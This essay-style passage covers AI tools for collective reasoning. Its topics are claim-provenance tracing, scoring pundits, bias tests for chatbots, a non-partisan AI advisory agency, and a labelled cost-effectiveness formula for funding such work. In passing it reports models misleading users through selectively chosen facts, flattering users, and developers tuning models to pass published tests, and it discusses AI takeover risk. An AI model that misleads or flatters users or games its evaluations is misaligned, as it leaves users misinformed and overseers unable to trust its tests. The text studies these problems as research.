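Provenance tracing, as Forethought describes it, would use software to split a document into individual claims and mark each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. The software would follow each claim's citations back to the original data, looking for circular references and conflicts of interest. A reader could then tap a claim and see, for example, that five news stories all relied on the same press release. In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber argues for attaching information about origin and authorship to texts and images, which would make tracing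 easier. He thinks AI makes the exact format less important.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to software that traces claims to their sources, but it warns that errors can accumulate when each AI step relies on the last. If a system followed each link correctly 95% of the time, it would trace a chain of ten links without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Finding where a claim came from also doesn't show whether it is true. Forethought would have the software rate each source's reliability, and people will dispute those ratings much more than who cited whom.

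A related tool would track people rather than claims. It would collect a public figure's statements and divide them into factual claims, predictions and promises. AI would check the claims against primary sources, compare the predictions with what happened, and see whether the person kept the promises. Forethought says that early prototypes exist and that assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

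Simple accuracy would be a poor way to score pundits. One who predicts only that popular incumbents will win could be right 95% of the time, while one who makes bold and useful predictions might be right 60%. Metaculus handles this by scoring forecasters relative to others who answered the same questions. Forethought also suggests noting who says anything interesting and recording deletions, since people could delete statements that have aged badly.

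Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing how public figures behave, not from readers who look up the ratings. A politician gains on average from a lie if its benefit (G) is greater than the chance of exposure (p) times the loss from exposure (C). If G is 10 and C is 50, the politician gains on average at a 5% chance of exposure, where the expected loss is 2.5, but not at 30%, where it is 15.

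The weak point is C. If supporters don't mind the lie, or dismiss the tool as partisan, exposure does the politician little harm, however likely it is. The same reader thought the larger task may be getting people to want accuracy, since they often repeat claims to show which side they are on. Forethought admits that unreliable sources would have a reason to attack the ratings or set up rival tools, and that people with bad ratings might sue.

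Forethought has offered designs and rough costs for these tools but no trials, so their effect on decisions is still unknown. It suggests starting with people who badly need the information, such as investors who trade on company statements. Those users would benefit first. The tools would help the least informed people only if a browser or social network later built them in, or if journalists used them and passed on what they learned.

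A single reliability score that everyone trusted would be a new dominant authority. Provenance tracing is safer in this respect because it shows users the evidence, which they can judge for themselves or submit to a rival rating system. Forethought's design for tracking people also lets users see how it calculates scores and change the method. That protects users who check or change it, but most would probably keep the default settings.

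### Testing what models tell people

As more people get their information from chatbots, testing the chatbots could matter more than checking individual claims. Forethought proposes public rankings of how well calibrated, clear and unbiased each model is. Few people would read the rankings, but journalists might, and developers tend to improve their models on the qualities that are measured.

Testers can check a model for bias with a "flip test", in which they ask it the same question twice and change only whose interests are at stake. Suppose they describe 200 corporate scandals, naming the model's own developer as the culprit in one version and a competitor in the other. If the model excuses its developer in 60% of cases and the competitor in 45%, the gap is about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. Testers can instead change the user's political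 views to see whether the model tells people on the left and right different things.

A consistent model could still tell everyone the same falsehood. It could also mislead people without saying anything false, as GPT-4o did in the conspiracy experiments by choosing suggestive facts. Finnveden suggests a test that could catch both problems, in which people talk to a model about a subject and then answer factual questions on related matters. If they do worse than people who didn't use the model, it is probably misleading them, even if every sentence passes a fact-check.

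The experiments on persuasion and sycophancy show that outside researchers can measure large differences between models, but they don't show whether publishing the results would lead developers to change their models or users to switch. Developers might also train a model to do well on the published test without making it more honest elsewhere, so Forethought recommends changing the tests from time to time.

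Tests of this kind also need correct answers to check against, so they can't show whether a model's view of digital minds is right, though they can show whether it flatters its users on the subject. In Marchal and colleagues' framework, trustworthy AI systems must be open to disproof as well as accurate, and society should keep "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own resilience. People who keep some ability to reason without AI have a better chance of noticing when every model makes the same mistake.

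Governments could turn some of these tests into law. Finnveden suggests requiring chatbots funded by political campaigns to cite their sources or take the same positions with every voter. Governments could also ban companies from paying developers to make their chatbots speak well of those companies. Finnveden is warier of laws against AI falsehoods in general, because whoever enforced them could use them to promote a political agenda. Independent tests would help most users without any effort on their part, provided several organisations ran the tests. If one organisation's certificate became compulsory, its mistakes would affect every chatbot on the market.

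### Advice that opposing parties could trust

Governments will make many of the decisions that are hardest to reverse, and Finnveden wants them to have their own source of AI advice. He proposes a non-partisan agency that would use the most advanced AI to analyse policy. It would be modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s to depend less on the president's budget office. Without such an agency, officials might have to rely on AI companies' advisers or on systems that the party in power controls.

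The Congressional Budget Office is some evidence that such an agency can win trust on both sides. In one survey, more than 30 economists agreed that it had issued credible forecasts of the effects of both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. The survey didn't ask whether Congress made better laws because of it. People can also eventually check budget forecasts against outcomes, but they may not be able to do this for advice on the rights of digital minds.

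Governments could instead let each department choose its own AI and have a separate body check that every system is honest and neutral. This would avoid making one agency the source of all advice, but the checkers would need enough expertise to catch a subtle bias. Finnveden suggests that developers could publish how they trained a model, or have it justify each answer in enough detail for others to check. An organisation with its own AI researchers could also repeat the main experiments or even the training. Most people can't do any of this, so they would have to rely on a track record or on someone they already trust.

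Finnveden wants many groups with different politics to each have a technically capable verifier they trust. Suppose, for example, that each party's verifier approves 60% of models biased in its favour and 10% of models biased against it. If the governing party's verifier decides alone, a model biased in that party's favour has a 60% chance of approval. If the opposition's verifier must also approve the model and judges independently, the chance falls to 6%. Requiring both approvals helps much less against errors the parties share. If each verifier has a 60% chance of approving a model that repeats something both parties wrongly believe, the model has a 36% chance of passing when the verifiers judge independently, and probably a higher one in practice because they will tend to miss the same things.

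The parties could also train their own truth-seeking AI systems and check whether they reach the same conclusions. This would cost far more than inspecting a single government model, but it would offer more protection, at least if the systems were trained on different data.

Finnveden thinks it could also help to ask officials, AI researchers, Democrats and Republicans what would convince them to trust an AI system. He admits that people are bad at predicting how they would react to such a vague and unfamiliar prospect. It would be a better test to put a proposal into practice and see who trusts the result.

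An agency that advised only the government would improve the government's judgement, but it could also leave everyone else less able to challenge what the government did. Finnveden argues that if the tools become powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need to get them at about the same time, so that each can keep the others in check.

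## Would these tools come anyway, and does it matter to build them early?

Companies will probably build many of these tools without help from governments or charities. Hedge funds already pay for better forecasts, and every AI developer wants its models to be good at research. Someone who spends money or a career on such tools now might only make them available a little sooner.

### The case for waiting

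*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) favours building early but also sets out the main reasons to wait. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. Where they haven't, a charity's project may displace a private one. For example, if a charity pays for a fact-checking service, a start-up that had planned one may build something else, leaving readers with about as much fact-checking as before.

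Automation could also make early work quick to repeat. Suppose five people spend 2027 and 2028 building a tool, and by the start of 2030 an AI system can build an equally good one in a weekend. The five have then given the world a year's use of the tool, plus any lasting benefits from that year. Other early work becomes obsolete, as older automatic translation tools did when deep learning arrived.

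Tools built around today's language models are especially vulnerable to being overtaken by better models, because much of the effort goes into "scaffolding", the software and instructions that take a general model through a task step by step. In his 2024 overview for Forethought, Finnveden predicts that future forecasting systems will decide for themselves when to look up a historical rate or consult another forecast. A start-up could therefore spend a year building scaffolding that a better general model would not need.

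In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, there is little point in paying more people to search for new drugs by hand. They also assume that users will prefer honest and reliable models, in which case competition would push developers to supply them. The experiments on sycophancy make that preference doubtful, because participants rated flattering answers as better and more trustworthy.

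It is unclear how much time early work could gain. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that the gain may be only weeks or months for the most lucrative applications, but many months or even years for ones that are less profitable or harder to imagine. Forethought does not expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades. These are guesses, but if they are right, the case for early work has to rest on fairly modest head starts.

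### Two tests for work that lasts

Finnveden proposes two tests for whether a project will still matter in a few years. The first is that more computing power won't solve the problem by default. This test comes from what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge of a subject. The second is that industry doesn't already have a strong incentive to solve it. For example, AI companies put huge effort into agents that can work for longer without help, so a small charity has little to add there, even though better agents would also be better researchers.

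Finnveden's two main examples in 2024 were software that writes and resolves forecasting questions, and experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth. FutureSearch has since built the forecasting software, which gives some support both to waiting and to building early. Finnveden had worried that the models of 2024 weren't quite good enough and that the next generation would make the job much easier, which was a reason to wait. But the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had paid FutureSearch to develop forecasting tests, so the software might have come later without early money. Now that several companies sell AI forecasts, work on general forecasting accuracy probably fails the second test.

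The experiments on people still seem to pass both. Researchers can test a future AI on old events by training it only on data from before them, but they can't test people this way, because people remember what happened. A study of how AI advice affects people's one-year forecasts therefore takes at least a year, however much computing power the researchers have.

Training a model on data in date order is another candidate. Saving copies during training would produce a series of models whose data ends in 2010, 2015 and so on, which researchers could use to study long-range forecasting. But a developer has to commit to this before an expensive training run begins, and is unlikely to do so unless smaller trials have already shown that it doesn't make the model worse.

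A project can fail both tests and still be useful. Its builders learn skills they can apply to the next generation of models, and an impressive demonstration might persuade a government or an AI company to invest. Finnveden is only somewhat convinced by the second benefit, because people may base their expectations on how clever a chatbot seems, regardless of its forecasting scores.

Extra computing power may also help much more in some subjects than in others. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) describes models that keep improving on a task when given far more computing power than they used on individual tasks in training. Tillman thinks this is probably easier to achieve where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. By the same logic, a model that can't tell a slightly better philosophical argument from a slightly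 worse one would gain little from thinking for longer. Tillman expects the method to spread to new subjects as models get better at noticing subtle progress, so this difference may shrink.

### What will hold the tools back next

According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), the main obstacle to good tools in 2024 was the quality of the underlying models. Many useful tools would now probably work with existing models, and the bigger problem is that nobody has put in the effort to build them. Once AI does most of the research and programming, Forethought expects this to matter less than a shortage of computing power, people's reluctance to adopt and trust the tools, and the lack of ground truth to check them against.

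If so, software that AI could soon write cheaply is a poor investment, and work that has to happen at human speed is a better one. For example, someone could collect a large set of human judgements about what wise decisions look like, or a research group could record its internal discussions so that a later AI can learn how its members work. Recording three years of real discussions takes three years, however much computing power a company has in 2030.

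Machines could also generate training data through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself, as the best Go programs did. Forethought recommends designing similar exercises for judgement now, because models might be able to learn from a good exercise before they can invent one. The rules of Go determine who has won. An exercise in clarifying concepts would need a comparable way to judge success, or the system might just learn to be persuasive.

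Forethought also wants tools to leave an audit trail that outsiders can inspect if people later disagree about which tools deserve trust. Such a record would be hard to create afterwards. An auditor in 2031 could test the current version of a chatbot, but couldn't find out what the 2027 version had told voters unless somebody had kept its answers. Small organisations with good incentives may be unable to afford to build the best tools, so Forethought suggests that they publish tests of other people's tools, which should cost less.

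Early users can show developers what works and get used to the tools before the stakes rise. But a good product alone is not enough to attract them. Forethought notes in its design sketches for forecasting and analysis tools that somebody inside an organisation has to risk their own reputation to get a new tool adopted, so developers need to find that person and learn what they would want from the tool.

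The history of human forecasting is discouraging. Open Philanthropy made at least 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million, partly to get numerical forecasts used in high-stakes decisions. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since closed its forecasting fund. It says that major decisions in fields like national security and public health still often depend on intuition or vague judgements. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argues that forecasting hasn't proved very useful despite work it estimates at thousands of person-years.

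The end of one fund doesn't prove the critic right, and AI forecasts may spread more easily than human ones did. But most institutions didn't adopt human forecasters' methods, even though the forecasters had a measurable advantage and years of funding, so building a good tool early doesn't ensure that institutions will use it.

### Advice has to come before the decision

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave to later, more capable AI. A problem can wait if it will arise only once AI can help solve it and no opportunity to prepare for it will disappear before then. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes people's preferences. Work on threats to collective reasoning can't wait, because AI may be able to disrupt public debate before it can help govern that disruption. Work on preventing seizures of power can't wait either,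 because a group that took control with AI's help would also control the later systems that might have reversed the takeover.

People may also have to make decisions very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and his colleagues would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course. At that pace, getting a tool six months earlier would mean having it during as much progress as now takes five years.

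One such decision is whether to let AI rapidly build better versions of itself, a process often called an intelligence explosion. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* suggests that people who trust near-human-level AI but fear what follows could work on improving its strategic advice. A reader responded that trustworthy AI advisers would warn that an intelligence explosion was dangerous, and humanity could coordinate around their advice. This plan fails if the warning comes when the process is already well under way, or if leaders don't believe it.

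Some obstacles to good advice are bureaucratic. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful publicly available AI models in 2025. Changing such rules and training staff takes time. Other obstacles are harder to remove. Officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty and ideology. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should start building trust in AI advice early. But the way these officials choose advisers is also a reason to doubt that better tools would change much, since a lack of good advice isn't their main problem.

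Finnveden also argues for starting early because reputations take years to build. However, developers replace their models so often that a forecaster's results from 2026 would be weak evidence about the model it used in 2031. An organisation could keep its reputation through these changes, and so could a test that had repeatedly identified the most accurate models.

Finnveden's veil of ignorance is the idea that people may accept a method more readily before they know which side it will favour. Suppose two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, each is 90% sure of being right, and a new method gives the right answer 75% of the time. Each should then expect a (0.9 × 0.75) + (0.1 × 0.25) = 70% chance that the method will support their answer. Both therefore have a reason to welcome it, although it can support only one of them.

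A parliament could agree in advance how much weight to give a method's answers and who would check them. Members could still break the agreement, but they would have to do so in public. The opportunity to do this may already be shrinking, since some people see ChatGPT as politically biased and find it less persuasive as a result.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about sharing power. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but whichever country had already won would have no reason to share. One difference is that people who feel sure they are right will readily agree to have their beliefs tested, while countries that feel sure of winning won't agree to share.

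### How soon will it matter?

The value of a head start depends on when the important decisions will come, which is uncertain. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra said she expects that in the early 2030s AI will outperform the best human experts at any remote computer task. The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from mid-2030 in February 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026.

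Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so the date could also move earlier again. Because the timing is so uncertain, it helps to compare the value of a head start if the decisions come soon with its value if they come decades from now.

Suppose a project makes a tool available six months sooner, and this affects a decision only if the decision falls within those six months. The chance that it does is 10% if the decision is equally likely to come at any time in the next five years, and 2% if the period is 25 years.

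Short timelines therefore make a small head start more valuable, but they also leave less time to gain one. A data-collection project that takes three years can't inform a decision two years away. If the important decisions are that close, it makes more sense to get existing tools to the few people who will make them. If the decisions are 25 years away, today's software will no longer be in use, and companies will have had plenty of time to build what is missing. Laws and standards may last longer. The last significant agreement on the use of outer space has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new ones by around 2027. Slow data collection and early audits seem most useful if the decisions come in the early 2030s, when the results would be ready but companies might not yet have caught up.

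The order of events matters as well as the date. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a "silent" path on which AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough quickly leads to superintelligence. People on that path should focus on making the superintelligence safe and could leave most other preparation until it exists. On another path, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, which affects how well they handle what follows.

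Forethought doubts that the silent path deserves most of the attention, because technological progress rarely makes such large jumps. It adds that only people working now can influence the first big change, while those who live through it can work on later ones, probably with much more help from AI.

### Entrenched tools and dangerous users

A tool that people adopt early might cause trust lock-in. Forethought replies that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and that it might be bad if the people who worry about this left the field to others. This is persuasive where companies are about to enter the market, but weaker where nobody else would build anything for years. In those areas, an early project would create an established product that wouldn't otherwise have existed, built on worse models than a later builder could use. Finnveden's second test favours these neglected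 areas, so Forethought's reply is least reassuring about some of the projects he likes best. Builders could reduce the risk by making it easy for users to move their data and settings to a rival.

Better judgement also helps people with bad aims. Forethought calls its proposed forecasting and analysis tools "double-edged swords" because they could help someone scheme for personal gain at everyone else's expense. If the tools kept improving with more computing power, as some of the models Tillman describes do, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm and are most likely to be beneficial if many people have them, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting.

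Some invented figures show why access matters. Suppose a plot to seize power has a 20% chance of working if nobody exposes it, and journalists have a 50% chance of exposing it in time. It then succeeds 10% of the time. Now suppose a planning tool would raise the plotters' 20% to 30% and the journalists' 50% to 70%. The plot would succeed 9% of the time if both sides had the tool, and 15% of the time if only the plotters had it.

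Equal access doesn't always cancel the harm. If the tool raised the journalists' chance to only 60%, the plot would succeed 12% of the time, more often than without the tool. This could easily happen, because plotters know their own plans and journalists have only public information. An early tool that only a few rich users can afford could therefore do more harm than a later one that everybody gets at once.

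Work on useful applications might also speed up AI as a whole, leaving less time to prepare for transformative AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this effect would be very small for something like negotiation software, which might add to the excitement about AI but could also draw talented people away from other AI work. The effect could be larger for tools that automate research, because methods that work in one field may help automate others. For those tools, they would weigh the lost preparation time against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

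## How much good would money spent on collective epistemics do?

Nobody seems to have rigorously estimated how much good spending on collective epistemics does. The published figures are either guesses about an ideal world or rough models of something slightly different. But we can still list what an estimate would need to include, try some numbers, and see which of them matter most.

Better judgement could prevent catastrophic mistakes while people are building transformative AI, such as giving a dangerous system control of something important. It could also make a society less likely to settle permanently on a false belief. These benefits need separate estimates, because a society could get through the transition safely and then mistreat digital minds for centuries, or could stay open-minded and still be taken over by an AI.

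### What people would prevent if they saw the risk clearly

In his 2024 overview for Forethought, Finnveden says that his probability of an AI takeover would "more than halve" if he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He thinks that the vast majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over but many underestimate the danger, so most of the risk comes from "unforced errors". He says the same about human extinction, because he thinks hardly anyone powerful wants it and strongly suspects that the rest could stop the few who do.

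This is one researcher's judgement about an ideal state. A funder can't learn from it how much closer any amount of money would bring us to that state.

It also doesn't quite show that better beliefs would cause the drop. Suppose half of all possible futures contain clear early warnings. In those futures, people judge the risk correctly, and the chance of a takeover is 4%. In the other half, they misjudge it, and the chance is 16%. The overall chance is 10%, and it falls to 4% once we learn that people will judge the risk correctly. But the warnings could account for the whole difference, for example by showing engineers what to fix. In that case, a tool that gave people an accurate estimate of the risk in the futures without warnings might hardly reduce it.

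People would also have to act on what they believed. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025), a guide from a careers advice organisation, points out that some bad decisions happen because people misunderstand the facts, and others because people who know about a problem do too little or fail to coordinate. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war, when a settlement would leave everyone better off, because they have trouble sharing information or making commitments others can rely on. The head of an AI company might likewise estimate the risk correctly and carry on because a rival would. More accurate forecasts wouldn't solve that problem, but tools for negotiating agreements and checking that people keep them might.

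### A formula with invented numbers

The two benefits can go into one formula:

gain = (T × h + P × L) × g × c

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Chance of a catastrophe during the transition | 10% |
| h | Share of that chance that good judgement would remove | 0.5 |
| P | Chance of a bad epistemic lock-in | 10% |
| L | Share of the future's value lost in a bad lock-in | 0.2 |
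| g | Share of the gap between present and good judgement that the programme closes | 1% |
| c | Counterfactual share, the part that would not have come about anyway | 0.2 |

All six values are invented, although h loosely follows Finnveden's claim. Suppose they describe a programme that costs $100 million. Closing the whole gap would be worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percentage points from avoided catastrophes and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 points from avoided lock-in. The programme closes 1% of the gap, which is worth 0.07 points, or 7 basis points. Only a fifth of that depends on the programme, so the gain is 1.4 basis points. Each basis point therefore costs about $71 million. Whether that is good value depends on what the same money could do elsewhere.

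Adding the two terms assumes that a catastrophe would destroy all of the future's value, so that a basis point of risk is worth a basis point of that value. MacAskill gives reasons to doubt this, since another species or civilisation might eventually take our place. If a catastrophe destroyed only a quarter of the future's value, the first term would fall from 5 points to 1.25 and the total gain would be 0.65 basis points. Lock-in would then account for most of the benefit.

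Some participants in debates about long-term giving consider the evidence for lasting lock-in so poor that they would remove the lock-in term and count only the risk of extinction. With these numbers, setting P to zero still leaves the programme a gain of 1 basis point, about 70% of the estimated benefit.

The formula also assumes that good judgement would prevent every bad lock-in but only half of all catastrophes. If good judgement prevented only half of the bad lock-ins too, the gain would be 1.2 basis points.

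### How much of the gap can a programme close?

The value of g matters far more than any of these changes. The other inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two or five, but a reasonable person could put g at 1% or at 0.01%.

| Share of the gap closed (g) | Gain in basis points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | $71 million |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | $710 million |
| 0.01% | 0.014 | $7.1 billion |

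We can estimate g by multiplying three fractions: the share of important decisions a tool reaches, the share of those in which its advice changes the decision-makers' minds, and the share of their error it then removes. If the tool reaches 10% of important decisions, changes minds in 20% of those and removes half of the error in each, g is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1%. If the fractions are instead 2%, 5% and 10%, g is 0.01%. Neither set of numbers is absurd, but the second looks closer to the history of human forecasting.

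A funder who can't choose between the rows could average them, weighting each by its probability. Giving the top row a 10% chance, the middle row 30% and the bottom row 60% produces an average g of about 0.14% and a gain of about 0.19 basis points. Nearly three quarters of that gain comes from the 10% chance that the programme does very well, so the estimate depends mostly on how likely the funder thinks that outcome is.

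The formula also assumes that closing 1% of the gap brings 1% of the benefit. The actual benefit could be much larger or much smaller. If the outcome depends on one decision by five people, a project that helps those five could be worth far more than the formula implies, while a project that slightly improves the judgement of a hundred million others might achieve almost nothing.

### Allowing for harm

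As written, the formula can't give a negative answer, even though a tool could entrench errors or help someone seize power. To account for this, we can multiply the gain by (1 − q) − q × b, where q is the chance that the programme does harm and b is the size of that harm relative to the good it would otherwise have done.

If there is a 20% chance that the programme does damage as large as the benefit, the multiplier is 0.6 and the gain falls from 1.4 to 0.84 basis points. If the damage would be three times as large as the benefit, the gain falls to 0.28 basis points. At four times the gain is zero, and beyond that the programme does harm on average. A larger g would then increase the expected harm, because a more influential programme would do more damage.

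Harm can occur without a malicious user. *Improving institutional decision making* warns that an institution can start making technically better decisions that benefit itself and harm the rest of the world. A reader suggested that an organisation learns fairly quickly whether a decision was good for itself, but finds it much harder to learn whether it was good for everyone in the long run. Developers who use their clients' feedback to improve an adviser would therefore tend to make it better at serving those clients.

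Funders have considered the danger but have not quantified it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which invited bids for AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, discusses whether such projects might speed up AI in general by producing training data or new benchmarks. It concludes that the net effect is more likely to be positive, partly because the sums are modest. 80,000 Hours also guesses that decision-making tools will prevent bad outcomes more often than they cause them, because it thinks few people have truly malicious aims. It considers fact-checkers much safer to build than tools for strategic planning or persuasion, so q and b should differ between projects.

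### Counting the same benefit twice

Some futures fall under both P and T. If an AI takes over and then controls what everyone believes, that is both a catastrophe and a lock-in. If half of the 10% chance of lock-in came from such cases, P should be 5%, and the gain would be 1.2 basis points.

The share that would have happened anyway is also easy to subtract twice. If a funder estimates g by comparing the world with the programme to the world without it, g already excludes that share. Multiplying by c as well would reduce the estimated benefit to a fifth of its true value. In the worked example, g therefore has to include everything the programme's tools achieve, even what others would have achieved without the programme.

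Adding up the benefits of different causes can also count the same avoided disaster more than once. If well-informed officials prevent a takeover, it can't also count as a success for the engineers who would otherwise have prevented it. If technical alignment research halves T before the tools arrive, the gain from avoided catastrophes also halves, and the total falls to 0.9 basis points. Three programmes that would each halve the risk on their own would together remove at most 87.5% of it if their effects were independent, but adding their separate effects gives 150%.

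### What others have estimated

Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* shows why estimates of this kind are so weak. It lists the methods a funder could use to judge work on existential risk and rates their feasibility. Sempere rates randomised trials as "impossible". An ordinary trial would need around 140 million copies of the world with the programme, and as many without, to detect a fall in risk from 10% to 9.99%. He rates Shapley values as "even more impossible". These divide credit for a result among its contributors by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could have joined.

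Sempere thinks a direct estimate of the reduction in risk is feasible with effort, but only "maybe" worth recommending. He does recommend checking a project's intermediate outputs and testing estimates against rough thresholds. For a forecasting tool, intermediate outputs might include how many officials use it and how often it changes their decisions. Researchers can run randomised trials on these, since there are many officials and many decisions. Sempere adds that he could not produce the piece today, because the behaviour of funding institutions has convinced him that it wouldn't be worth the effort.

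*A landscape analysis of institutional improvement* provides the closest published estimate, though it covers efforts to improve decision-making in general rather than AI tools. It estimates that spending $100 million on each of ten leading institutions would reduce existential risk over the next hundred years by about one percentage point in total. That is about 10 basis points per $100 million, seven times the gain in the worked example. Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the Executive Office of the US President and the US National Security Council rank in the top ten over both ten-year and hundred-year horizons.

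By one reader's account of the model, spending $100 million would halve the existential risk that comes from the president's office, but 40% of that improvement would have happened anyway. The resulting reduction is 13.5 basis points, which implies that the office accounts for a risk of about 0.45% (0.45% × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.135%). This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that $100 million can halve the risk from one of the most powerful offices in the world. If the money removed only 1% of that risk, the reduction would be about 0.27 basis points.

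One of the analysts replied that the model was meant to rank institutions, and that people should be extremely sceptical of its absolute figures. The reader still thought the estimate quite optimistic. Another reader questioned the ranking because powerful and prominent organisations are often harder to influence. This reader added that a new practice may spread better if a city or a state tries it first.

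80,000 Hours judges the field's value without calculating it. It rates AI for societal decision-making as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, and would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people in the field. It warns that some of the work will achieve very little and some could do harm. It also says that some researchers, including those at Forethought, are more optimistic, and that it may be underrating the field. At an invented figure of $200,000 per person per year, three hundred people would cost $60 million a year, so the worked example describes a programme of roughly the size 80,000 Hours has in mind.

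### Who pays for this work now

Current spending on collective epistemics is small. In 2025, 80,000 Hours counted only a handful of projects building tools to improve it, while billions of dollars were going into more general AI agents. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks in the summer and autumn of 2025. Fellows were to design and test tools that help people reason and coordinate, which the foundation said could be "decisive in averting existential risk". Twenty stipends at the highest rate would total $1 million.

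Coefficient Giving planned a larger program to fund AI tools for forecasting and reasoning. It intended to distribute $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years, and applications closed in February 2026. The funder expected AI companies to fix glaring factual errors themselves, because such errors hurt sales, but to leave subtler biases in place. So it asked for work that companies might not do, including fact-checkers, software that traces a claim to its source, and experiments on how well informed people are after talking to a model.

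The funder said it would judge applications mainly by how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could affect high-stakes decisions if it did. This amounts to an informal estimate of g. The funder also expected only a minority of the projects to deal directly with global catastrophic risks. Much of the benefit might therefore have been ordinary, such as better court rulings or less wasteful policies, which the formula leaves out.

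Later that month Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and would probably support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as one for work on transformative AI. It doesn't say in the notices on its website that earlier grants had failed.

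More money has gone into forecasting by people than into AI tools for judgement. In May 2022 Coefficient Giving gave Metaculus a single $5.5 million grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2026). Public money helped start the field, since superforecasting grew out of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored in the early 2010s. Governments' current spending on such tools is harder to add up.

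### Have forecasting grants paid off?

This earlier spending is the closest we have to a test of whether money can improve collective judgement, and people who know the field disagree about the result. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Its author would gain status if forecasting turned out to be useful, but can't find decisions that are demonstrably better because of it. People working on other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens outside cages, or to some 200,000 people saved by a malaria charity.

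Some funders defend risky grants by saying that one great success can make up for many failures. The critic agrees, but says that these funders must then look for successes and stop if they find none. The critic also argues that if forecasts were valuable, funders would pay teams to answer important questions, but most of the money has gone into platforms and software. Private investors have meanwhile put billions of dollars into the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on things like individual basketball players' statistics. The critic suspects that forecasting survives because it is an enjoyable part of the movement's culture.

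The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received a large share of the grants, responded in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*. He says that the institute has advised senior American national security officials and that its work has informed AI companies' policies on handling more capable models. Most of the details are confidential. The public examples include a forecasting tournament on existential risk that helped inspire a round of grants for better AI benchmarks, and citations of the institute's research in reports that policymakers read, such as the *International AI Safety Report*.

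He would compare the institute with think tanks and with organisations that publish data for anyone to use, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. He thinks most evaluations of such organisations have been disappointing. He concedes that forecasting research has had far less impact than he had long hoped, that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that he is uncertain whether the research will have enough impact in future. His main reason for hope is that AI may soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper.

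Critics in the discussion replied that informing a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. One doubted that AI companies would have behaved differently without the institute's advice. The same person worried that the advice might have made their policies worse, because superforecasters in the institute's 2023 tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 1% or less, which the commenter considered ludicrously low. The chief executive answered that the institute's work with companies had so far mostly concerned AI's role in biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and subject experts tend to agree.

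This dispute also affects the formula's result. If the low forecasts are right and T is 1% instead of 10%, the gain in the worked example falls to 0.5 basis points. If those forecasts are wrong, spreading them could do harm. So people who disagree about the size of the risk can't agree on whether a given forecasting grant helped.

They also disagree about how visible a success would be. Someone might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the grants worked, and expect a failure to produce impressive public evidence 5% of the time. If a success would produce such evidence 90% of the time, seeing none should lower that 50% to about 10%. If most successes stay confidential and only 40% would produce such evidence, seeing none should lower it only to 39%. The critic has offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and look at the private cases, which would help more than further argument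 about the public ones.

A commenter connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, proposed that people in the field pool their unpublished cases and make rough estimates. Organisations that together spend over $100 billion a year have shown interest in forecasts, though the commenter expects most of them to do nothing substantive with the results. If forecasts influenced 1% of that spending and made it 1% more useful, they would be worth $10 million a year, but both percentages are invented. The critic distrusts all calculations that multiply a small percentage by a very large number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages, and this objection applies equally to g.

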